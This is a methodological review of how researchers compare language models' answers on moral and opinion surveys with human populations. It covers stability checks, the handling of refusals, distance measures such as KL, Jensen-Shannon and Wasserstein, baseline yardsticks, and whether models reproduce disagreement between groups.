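Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first checked whether the models' answers were stable, using 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' data. They reversed the order of the options and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an answer. The resulting shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size could easily change which country a model appears closest to.

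They also had the models choose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Requiring the models to explain themselves first moved the ratings on long-term versus short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but moved those on attitudes to hierarchy by only 0.015. A model that is stable on one topic may therefore be unstable on another.

Khan and colleagues next tested whether agreement on some issues predicts agreement on others. They had the models answer a standard survey of six cultural dimensions as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by all six dimensions and by fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groupings matched the full one little better than chance. The match improved as they added dimensions, though some improvement was inevitable because the full set includes the smaller ones. Human data showed the same pattern, so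 even for people, agreement with a country on a few issues is a poor guide to agreement on the rest.

Khan and colleagues last tested steering by telling models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. An automatically optimized prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's views than a steered model.

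These ratios probably exaggerate the failure. A country's answers are averages over many people, and such averages tend to be close together, while a model at temperature zero gives one answer to each question. A single real Brazilian's answers would probably also be farther from the Brazilian average than the Mexican average is. A fairer test would compare the steered model with individual respondents, or compare whole distributions of answers.

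Khan and colleagues also showed how much the answer options matter. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found similar unequal preferences on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added "no preference" as a midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. A model should therefore get the same options as the human respondents, including any neutral one.

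### GPT models on a cultural map

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map places each country on two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The positions come from answers to ten survey questions on topics such as happiness, trust, God, homosexuality and abortion. A statistical method called principal component analysis compresses these answers into two coordinates.

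Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five GPT models on this map along with 107 countries and territories. The version published in 2024 includes GPT-4o. They told each model that it was "an average human being", varied that phrase in ten ways for all but the oldest model, and averaged the results. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and all five models leaned toward self-expression.

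Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country reduced its average distance from the 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose to 2.43. Even the first set of answers was not quite a default, because GPT-4o had been told to answer as an average human being. It resembled Finland in that role, but its answers might differ with no role assigned.

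Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models, nine of them small open ones. Their 30 English prompts combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). The ten models they could place all fell in the self-expression half of the map, as Tao and colleagues' models had.

The exact positions were much less stable. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, about as far as GPT-4o's average distance from all the countries in the earlier study. The same change moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Tao and colleagues reported the average over several wordings, which doesn't show this spread, so a point on the map needs a region of uncertainty around it.

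### What the noise-to-signal ratio compares

To judge whether the answers were reliable enough to interpret, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt runs with ten random seeds, the numbers that start the random sampling. The second, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The third, σ_culture, is the standard deviation between the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that there is more noise than difference between models. That happened for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, or 42%. (Three more pairs had no ratio because of refusals.)

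| Model and question | σ_seed | σ_prompt | σ_culture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, happiness (1–4) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o, abortion (1–10) | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, homosexuality (1–10) | 0 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 |
| AceGPT-7B, abortion (1–10) | 4.12 | 3.97 | 1.46 | 5.56 |

Despite its name, σ_culture measures differences between models rather than cultures, so it depends on which models the researchers include. If all 12 gave nearly the same answer, even slight noise would push the ratio above 1, and adding one model with unusual answers would lower the ratio for all the others. The ratio shows whether one model can be told apart from another, but Tao and colleagues wanted to know which country a model is closest to.

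To tell which country's moral views a model mirrors, we should divide the model's noise by the spread between countries. GPT-4o's total noise on abortion is 2.01. If national averages had a standard deviation of 2.5, the ratio would be 0.80, instead of the 1.38 we get from the spread between models, and the abortion question would pass. The ratio would rise on any question where countries differ less than models do.

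Adding the two standard deviations also overstates the noise if they are independent, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. Taking the square root of the summed squares gives a combined noise of 1.42 for GPT-4o on abortion and a ratio of 0.97, just under the threshold of 1. The ratio also describes a single answer, and averaging over 30 prompts is much more precise, so the average can still be useful when the ratio is above 1.

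A low ratio can be misleading too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes on homosexuality, but 25 of the other 29 prompts drew a different answer than the first prompt did. Its σ_seed is zero only because the model was run at deterministic settings. The 42% is therefore good evidence that a single prompt is often not enough to place a model, but it doesn't show how often a model is indistinguishable from a particular country.

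### Refusals are nonresponse

Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic speakers, did the same for the question on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that these questions are among those that best separate countries on the map. A comparison that drops them measures agreement only on the remaining topics, such as happiness and trust, so a model could look close to a country because the topics on which they might differ were left out.

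People also skip sensitive questions. In the European Social Survey data used in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), people most often skipped the questions about where they stood on the left-right scale (14.9%) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). Each question was refused completely by at least one model, and the main analysis left both out.

How often a model refuses also depends on how the researcher asks. Llama 3.1-8B never answered the homosexuality question at temperature zero but answered it in 3 of 10 runs at temperature 1. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models refused less often when they reasoned first. One model's refusals fell from 116 to 44 of 3,160 answers. In Hung's study, 92.3% of answers were usable when the prompt described intensity in words, compared with 71.9% when it asked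 for an exchange rate between outcomes. Two studies of the same model can therefore get different results because they are missing different answers.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether abortion is ever justifiable and gets 40 answers of "yes", 10 of "no" and 50 refusals, while 55% of the target population says yes.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Exclude the refusals | 80% yes, 25 points above the population |
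| Report them separately | 40% yes, 10% no, 50% refused |
| Bound the result | Between 40% and 90% yes |

Excluding refusals is the most common choice and the riskiest, because it assumes that the model would have answered the same way in the runs where it refused as in the runs where it answered. Counting every refusal first as "no" and then as "yes" gives lower and upper bounds on the model's share of "yes" answers. The population's share, 55%, falls within these bounds, so these data can't show that the model differs from the population.

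Reporting refusals separately seems best for default answers, since a refusal is what a user would see. A person who refuses usually has an unstated opinion, but a model may have no hidden answer to recover. Bounds are more useful when the claim needs a single number. If a model's average distance from a country is 0.10 on eight questions and it refuses two more, its average distance on all ten could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. Either way, the researcher should treat people's missing answers the same way.

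Filling the gaps with a made-up value is worse than any of these. Nguyen and Ahmad assigned AceGPT-7B the midpoint of the national pride scale. The model then appeared near East Asian and Eastern European countries, but they don't treat that as a real position because the midpoint didn't come from the model.

### A minimum design

A reasonable minimum is to ask the original question under five differently worded instructions, with the options in both original and reversed order, and to run each combination five times, for 50 answers per question. For a scale such as "never" to "always", reversing the options is better than shuffling them, which would put the steps out of sequence. Paraphrases of the question are worth adding as a separate check, with the main result still based on the original wording.

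The wordings and orders matter more than the number of runs. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which increasing the number of runs from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. It also makes sense to average the five runs within each of the ten combinations before calculating the uncertainty. If those ten averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 on a 10-point scale, the standard error of the overall average is 0.8 / √10, or about 0.25. Treating all 50 answers as independent would give about 0.11 and make the result look more than twice as precise as it is.

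The researcher should record the exact model version, the date and the temperature, because a company can change a model without announcing it. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that studies of simulated respondents usually report only one version of each model, which is enough only for a claim about that version. A claim about "GPT" or "Claude" needs separate results for at least two releases, and a claim about language models in general also needs models from several companies. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the design in advance, so that researchers can't try several prompts and publish only the one that gives the most striking match.

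## Measuring the distance between model and population

Once a researcher has a weighted set of human answers and a stable set of model answers, they can calculate the distance between the two in several ways. The choice of method can change which of two models is closer to a population.

### A divided population

Suppose half of a population answers 1 on a five-point question and the other half answers 5. Model A always answers 3. Model B answers 5 in 90% of runs and 1 in the other 10%. A third program picks one of the five options at random.

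| | Model A | Model B | Random program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Infinite | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 1 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Wasserstein score (1 is a perfect match) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Model A's mean matches the population's exactly, although the model never gives an answer that anyone in the population gives. Model B's mean is off by 1.6. On the Wasserstein score, Model B does better than Model A (0.6 to 0.5), but the random program does better than both.

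The difference of means is the model's average answer minus the population's. The population's average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, and Model B's is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. This measure ignores how the answers are spread around the average. With several questions, researchers often square the differences so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel out:

mean squared difference = average over all questions of (model mean − human mean)²

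The mean squared difference also ignores spread. It gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 2 points counts as much as four errors of 1 point. Its square root is easier to interpret because it is in the units of the answer scale.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares of answers on each option. If h is the share of people who chose an option and m is the model's share, then:

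KL divergence = sum over options of h × ln(h / m)

For Model B this gives 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.51. The result is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give, as with Model A. It also changes if we swap h and m, which gives 0.37 for Model B. According to *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025), swapping them could even reverse a conclusion about whether a model represents people. For real data, Jindřich Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* reports a KL divergence between the United States and the United Kingdom of 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other.

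Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with a, the average of the two:

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ × KL(h, a) + ½ × KL(m, a)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance.

KL and Jensen-Shannon ignore the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that everyone answers with "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" would get the same score, although the first is much closer to what people think.

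Wasserstein distance does take the order into account. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it from cumulative shares, meaning the share of answers at or below each option:

Wasserstein distance = sum over all options but the last of |human cumulative share − model cumulative share|

In the example, the population's cumulative share is 0.5 at each of the first four options, and Model B's is 0.1. The distance is therefore 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so the score is 1 − 1.6/4 = 0.6.

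Wasserstein distance treats every step on the scale as equally large, though the step from "never justifiable" to "rarely" may be a bigger moral difference than the one from "rarely" to "sometimes". It also can't handle unordered options, or a refusal, which has no place on the scale. Jensen-Shannon distance can treat a refusal as one more option. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports both distances and their average.

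The lowest possible Wasserstein score depends on how divided the population is, so the score isn't a percentage of agreement. Against the divided population in the example, no model can score below 0.5, so Model A's score is the worst possible. Against a population where everyone answers 1, the score can fall to 0. Groups with divided opinions tend to get higher scores, which helps explain why models have looked closest to the groups with the most evenly spread answers.

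### The correlation trap

Many studies instead report a correlation across questions, which measures how well the model's averages rise and fall with people's:

correlation = sum of (h − mean of h) × (m − mean of m) / √(sum of (h − mean of h)² × sum of (m − mean of m)²)

The correlation between human and model averages across questions ignores the level of the averages and how far apart they are. Suppose people's averages on three questions are 1, 2 and 3. If the model's are 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is two points too high on every question. The correlation is also 1 if the model's averages are 1, 3 and 5, which are twice as far apart as people's. Because it uses only averages, it also ignores the spread of answers to each question.

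The best-known correlation in this literature comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. They compared human and GPT-3.5 ratings of 464 short scenarios from five published papers, such as shouting at a waiter, taking someone's parking spot and rescuing a person from an oncoming car. The human ratings were the averages from those papers, on a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). GPT-3.5 rated the scenarios after seeing another 16 as examples. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human averages, and at more than 0.93 with the averages for every gender and age group in one of the five datasets.

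Dillion and colleagues called the result an anecdote and noted that language models approximate average judgments better than they capture variation. They also found that GPT-3.5, unlike people, did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and that it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, had Americans from an online panel rate 30 of these scenarios again. Four models' ratings correlated with the new human averages at 0.97 to 0.99. But GPT-4o-mini, one of the models at 0.99, gave more extreme ratings than people did on 29 of the 30 scenarios. Based on the paper's published averages, its rating differed from the human one by about 0.9 points on a typical scenario. For example, people rated executing surrendering troops at −2.49 on average, while the model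 rated it −4 every time.

The correlation was high because nearly all 30 scenarios describe something clearly good or clearly bad. People's averages were all either above 2 or below −1.9. A program that gave every good act a 4 and every bad act a −4 would also correlate at 0.99 with those averages. So a correlation of 0.99 on these scenarios shows only that a model can tell good acts from bad ones. The full set of 464 scenarios is more varied and needs its own check, but the same program would be a sensible baseline there too.

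Correlation also depends on how widely the human averages vary. When Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of each scenario by altering a few words, the models' correlations with people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. This was probably partly because the human averages were closer together, but the models also missed some changes in meaning. For example, people rated trapping rats as fairly moral (1.24), while GPT-4o-mini rated it −1.59.

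Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, object that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. They wrote 72 new versions, and four models' ratings of these correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95. This is good evidence that models can rate new scenarios, although it doesn't explain the mistake about rats.

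Their study also shows that the model with the highest correlation isn't always the closest. Across 144 scenarios, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the averages of 727 Americans, at 0.97, but its mean squared difference was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for the smaller Qwen-3-32B. The square roots of these figures show that GPT-5 was typically off by about 1 point and Qwen by about 0.75. The same happened with questions about family values in 32 countries, where GPT-4.1 had a higher correlation than Llama 3.3 (0.60 against 0.50) but a larger squared difference (0.43 against 0.34).

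Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes another case, in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two GPT models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. One model used only nine different scores across all 60 and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. As a result, the models gave identical scores to some situations that people saw as very different.

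Correlation is a suitable measure for testing whether a model ranks acts from worst to best much as Americans do. Testing whether the model's judgments match Americans' also requires measuring how the two sets of judgments differ in level and spread.

### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues' OpinionQA established the method of comparing whole distributions of answers. Its 1,498 questions come from 15 Pew surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021. They cover topics from guns and gender to privacy and driverless cars, so only some are moral questions. OpinionQA defines 60 groups of Americans by twelve traits, including religion, income and political ideology.

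The study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, ranging from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. The score for a set of questions compares a model's next-token probabilities with the human shares:

score = average over all questions of 1 − (Wasserstein distance / (N − 1))

N is the number of options, not counting refusal, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. The researchers numbered the options in order and compared refusals separately. If the last option was a noncommittal one such as "neither", they placed it at the average of the other options' numbers. Later studies have also used this score. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), for instance, uses it to compare models with people around the world.

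OpinionQA includes two human baselines. First, Santurkar and colleagues compared each of the 60 groups with the American public, and every group was closer to the public than any of the nine models was. Second, they compared pairs of groups with each other on contentious topics. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change.

The climate comparison sets a model's average over all the questions against two parties' answers on a single divisive topic. A better comparison would score both on the same questions. The comparison with the 60 groups does this, but it is somewhat unfair to the models because each group is part of the public. If a group makes up 30% of the public, its distance from the whole public is only 70% of its distance from everyone else.

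Models trained with human feedback were often farther from the public's opinions than base models were. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, and its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. It matched the most common answers of liberals and moderates well, but not their full range of opinion. All nine models were poor matches for the opinions of people aged 65 or over, widowed people and those who often attended religious services.

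Steering helped most models a little. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and kept whichever prompt worked best for each question. Although this method favors steering, the models still matched some groups better than others. The closest group also varied by topic. For example, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal overall but closest to conservatives on religion.

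These results are now history. All nine models are several generations old, and the scores are no guide to whom a current model resembles.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one chat model from Anthropic. They measured its similarity to a country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's and the country's answer distributions, averaged over the questions that the country's respondents had answered.

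Jensen-Shannon suits questions whose options have no order, such as whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. It is less suitable for the many questions whose options run from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Durmus and colleagues note, however, that their method works with other similarity measures.

By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model often gave nearly all the probability to one option. On a question about democracy and the economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

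When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model's answers became most similar to that country's, but they could still match poorly. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42% called it acceptable. Asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people in the countries where those languages are mainly spoken.

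These findings, too, are history, since they describe a single model from 2023.

### How far apart countries are

A model's distance from a country is easier to judge when compared with the distances between countries. Libovický calculated these for the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China, using 143 World Values Survey questions with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The mean squared difference between two countries' average answers ranged from 0.009 for the United States and the United Kingdom to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. The square roots of these figures give typical differences of about 9% and 26% of the scale.

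He then gave the questions to four small open models. He had one of them, a Mistral model, reason before answering, and he sampled many answers. Its mean squared difference from the United States was 0.022. Western countries differed from one another by 0.009 to 0.024, so the model seemed about as close to the United States as another Western country is. When he used the same prompt but took only the model's most likely output, the difference was 0.188, far more than the difference between Germany and Iran.

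The 0.188 comes from comparing single answers with averages over many people, as in Khan and colleagues' test of steering. If individual answers in a country have a standard deviation of 0.3 on this scale, a typical resident's mean squared difference from the country's average is 0.09, which is also larger than the one between Germany and Iran.

Which method looked better sometimes depended on the measure. When Llama 3 gave direct answers in English, switching from its most likely output to sampling reduced the mean squared difference between the model and the United States from 0.098 to 0.073. But the KL divergence rose from 1.71 to 2.99, so by that measure the sampled answers were a worse match.

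Libovický also tested whether models combine views as people do. In his example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, across people in the survey and across repeated runs of the model. He then measured the distance between the two tables of correlations.

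By this measure, any two of the six countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while the Mistral setup that had come closest to the American averages was 1.62 from the United States. Its answers were too strongly correlated, so one answer from a run revealed more about the others than one answer from a person would. Asking all the questions in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers, may explain part of this. Still, the result shows that a model can match a country's average on each question without combining those views as people there do.

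### Choosing yardsticks

A distance is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, even when it is converted to a score from 0 to 1. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts in security surveys. Agreement looked high when the score was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but much lower for most models when the score was based on a chi-square distance. The two scores use different scales, so a high score on one and a low score on the other don't necessarily conflict.

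A study should report at least four yardsticks, each calculated on the same questions and with the same measure as the model's distance:

- Another human group, such as a neighboring country. This shows whether the model is as close to the target population as other people are.
- A random half of the human sample, compared with the other half. This shows how much distance to expect from sampling error alone.
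- Uniform answers, with an equal share on every option. A model that doesn't beat them hasn't matched the population better than a program with no information about it.
- A constant midpoint, meaning the middle of the scale on every question. This shows whether a model looks close only because it avoids extreme answers.

A researcher can make almost any model look good by picking two human groups that strongly disagree, so it makes sense to choose the groups in advance and to include one similar to the target population.

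For the split halves, the researcher should repeat the random division many times. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) did this for a scale measuring belief in a just world. The Wasserstein distance between halves was about 0.05, with 95% of the results between 0.02 and 0.09. Across many model setups, the distance from the human data averaged 0.19, with the central 95% of setups between 0.04 and 0.36. Some setups therefore matched people as well as one half of the sample matched the other, and reporting only the best one would have been very misleading.

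Splitting the human sample in half can also show that a detectable difference is unimportant. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, the two halves' scenario averages differed by a mean of 0.23 points, and the difference was significantly greater than zero in all 1,000 splits. A model's errors can likewise be statistically significant without being large. But comparing those errors with the difference between halves slightly favors the model. Each half contains only half the people, so the typical difference between halves is about twice the random error in the full sample's average. The comparison also leaves out any error from who chose to answer the survey, since that affects both halves equally.

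In a hypothetical study using five-point questions, a model's answers are at an average Wasserstein distance of 0.30 from Germany's. Split halves of the German sample are 0.05 apart, and Austria is 0.15 from Germany. A program that answers uniformly at random is 0.70 from Germany, and one that always picks the midpoint is 0.90 away. The model is much closer to Germany than either program is, but twice as far from it as Austria is.

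Repeating the comparison with a second measure is also useful. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reports Wasserstein distance alongside Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, both of which ignore the order of the options. If Austria were closer to Germany than the model was by Wasserstein distance but farther by Jensen-Shannon, the model would probably be choosing the same options as Germans but missing by more steps when it differed. The researcher should then report both results, because whether the model is closer to Germany than Austria is would depend on the measure.

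## Checking whether disagreement within a population is reproduced

A model can match a population's overall answers and still be wrong about who holds which view. Suppose a country has three equally large groups, and 80% of Group A, 50% of Group B and 20% of Group C approve of divorce. Overall approval is 50%. A researcher steers one model to answer as members of each group, and it approves 50% of the time in all three roles. A second model approves 20% of the time as Group A, 50% as Group B and 80% as Group C. Both match the national figure, but the first shows no disagreement between groups, and the second swaps the groups with the highest and lowest approval.

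A researcher who measures the distance only for the whole country will miss both errors. To find them, the researcher needs a separate set of steered or predicted answers for each group.

### Machine bias

*Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) compared steered answers with World Values Survey data on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. *Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced the study, describes its design. Boelaert and colleagues took respondents from five countries and three survey waves and sorted them by country, wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status into 687 groups of at least 20 people (639 for ideology). They then gave each model interview-style prompts describing people with these characteristics.

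The models' answers varied too little between groups. On happiness, the median distance between two human groups' answers was 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the description of the group was changed for one model, Mixtral-8x7B, the median distance between its answers was 0.033, less than a third as large.

Each model also had its own usual answer to a question, and its error for a group depended mostly on how far the group was from that answer. In some cases this distance explained 93% to 95% of the variation in error. The best-represented group was whichever one was closest to the model's usual answer, and Boelaert and colleagues found that the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. They call this combination of low variation in answers and shifting errors "machine bias".

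Earlier researchers had mostly argued either that models can represent populations or that they favor particular social groups. Machine bias is a third possibility, in which the group a model most resembles changes from topic to topic, so the question "whose views?" may have no answer. A model might be closest to young graduates on divorce, to retired farmers on euthanasia and to middle-aged shopkeepers on tax evasion. Averaging over the three topics would still produce a closest group, but the model wouldn't share that group's outlook, or anyone else's. Santurkar and colleagues allowed for this in 2023 by asking whose opinions "(if any)" models reflect.

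One way to check is to split the questions into random halves many times and see whether the same group is closest to the model in both halves. If it rarely is, the study has no good evidence that the model mirrors that group.

Four questions are too few to show that a model's errors are random in general, though, because a slight but consistent lean might appear only over dozens of questions. Some errors on moral questions do seem consistent. Both Zewail and colleagues and Kirgis found that models put too much weight on care and too little on purity, a pattern that purely random errors would be unlikely to produce.

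### The three parts of Population Fidelity

Da Silva and colleagues turned these ideas into a score with three components. All of them use d, the Wasserstein distance divided by its largest possible value. On a yes-or-no question, d is the difference between the two shares of "yes".

Accuracy measures how well the model matches each group:

accuracy = 1 − average over groups of d(group's answers, model's answers for that group)

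Adaptability measures whether the groups differ by the right amount overall:

A = median d between pairs of groups in the model / median d between pairs of groups in the survey

adaptability = the smaller of A and 1/A

Structure measures whether the pairs of groups that are farthest apart in the survey are also farthest apart in the model. The researcher lists the distance between every pair of groups, once for the survey and once for the model, and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. A negative correlation counts as zero.

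structure = the larger of 0 and the rank correlation between the two lists

The overall score is the cube root of the product, so a model that fails completely on one component scores zero:

Population Fidelity Score = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

The table shows the results of these formulas for the invented country and four invented models. Each model's overall approval rate is 50%, the same as the country's.

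| | Approval in A, B, C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that swaps B and C | 80%, 20%, 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed model | 20%, 50%, 80% | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Muted model | 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.85 |

The flat model's errors are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so its accuracy is 0.80. The model that swaps two groups is equally accurate and has the right amount of variation, but it puts A farthest from B when A is really farthest from C.

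A weakness of the score is that the reversed model gets 0.84, almost the same as the muted model, which understates the differences between groups but has them all in the right order. Structure depends only on how far apart groups are, not on which is more approving, so the reversal affects only accuracy. It makes sense to also report the correlation between the groups' average answers in the survey and in the model, which is −1 for the reversed model and +1 for the muted one.

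Da Silva and colleagues reused Boelaert and colleagues' questions and groups. They tested six open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and the older Mixtral. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of getting an answer, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06.

An accuracy of 0.83 is lower than that of a program that gave every group the survey's average answer, which scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. The program was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. Structure was the weakest component in 159. Models sometimes showed too much variation as well as too little. Nine of the 52 combinations that used models as released exaggerated the differences between groups, and the rank correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine.

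Training models on survey answers didn't fix this. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned the open models on answers from Germany or Mexico, leaving out the four test questions. The average answers of the models trained on Mexican data moved closer to Mexico's, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their Population Fidelity Score within Mexico fell by 0.010. A researcher who checked only the national average would have concluded that the training worked.

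The 164 combinations come from only eight models and four questions, so they are far from independent tests. The human groups are also small, averaging about 39 people, and chance alone makes small groups look different. If everyone came from a population that was 30% very happy, 55% fairly happy, 12% not very happy and 3% not at all happy, two random groups of 39 would still typically be about 0.06 apart. That is too little to explain the gap between 0.115 and 0.033, but even a perfect model would get a structure score below 1 because of it. Comparing random halves of each group would show how far below 1 a perfect model would score.

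### Evidence from moral questions

None of the four questions is about whether an act is right or wrong, so applying these results to moral views is an inference. Moral views might be easier to reproduce, because many are closely tied to religion and politics, or harder, because developers train models to respond to moral topics in particular ways.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale. Each model answered as 1,144 invented people, described by 26 attributes such as age, country, hobbies and political ideology. Ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same rating in all 1,144 roles on 17 of the scenarios. Another, CoSER-Llama-8B, used the whole scale, but its ratings were no more closely related to the assigned ideology. This looks like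 the structure problem again, but no people rated these scenarios for comparison. If few of the scenarios are politically divisive, ideology might not explain much of the disagreement among people either.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models answer as real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. Two of the six test questions were moral questions about whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of people's answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio was 1.22 before any training to follow instructions and 0.59 after the first stage of that training. The most accurate model, which Ziaei fine-tuned on other questions from the survey, gave the respondent's exact answer 57.9% of the time, but its ratio was only 0.50.

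Some narrowing is natural when a model makes its single best guess about each person. If the best possible guesses from a description have a correlation of 0.5 with the real answers, they will have half the spread of those answers. If the model had assigned realistic probabilities to the less likely answers, sampling from them would have restored much of the spread. But in Ziaei's test, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the model's answers, and the ratio rose only to 0.51.

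Studies of moral dilemmas have similar results. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models' judgments match people's when most people agree, but don't capture the range of judgments on dilemmas that divide people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models tend to settle on one recommendation about which patient should receive a kidney, even when people persistently disagree. Mohammadi and colleagues found that models also understate moral differences between societies. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models understate moral disagreement, but less evidence about whether they assign moral views to the wrong groups.

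### How answers fit together

Views on different questions are correlated across groups as well as across individuals, as in Libovický's comparison. For example, groups that are stricter than average about divorce may also be stricter about abortion.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams and colleagues tested whether steered models reproduce such links, using 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. They compared two ways of steering Phi-3, a small language model. One was a persona prompt telling the model whose perspective to take. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums, such as one where people ask Germans questions. Each steered model answered every question 500 times.

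On single questions, persona prompts and fine-tuning both usually brought the model's answers closer to the group's, and fine-tuning did better for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompts made the answers even less varied, often reducing them to one stereotypical reply. The fine-tuned versions often showed more disagreement within a group than the survey did.

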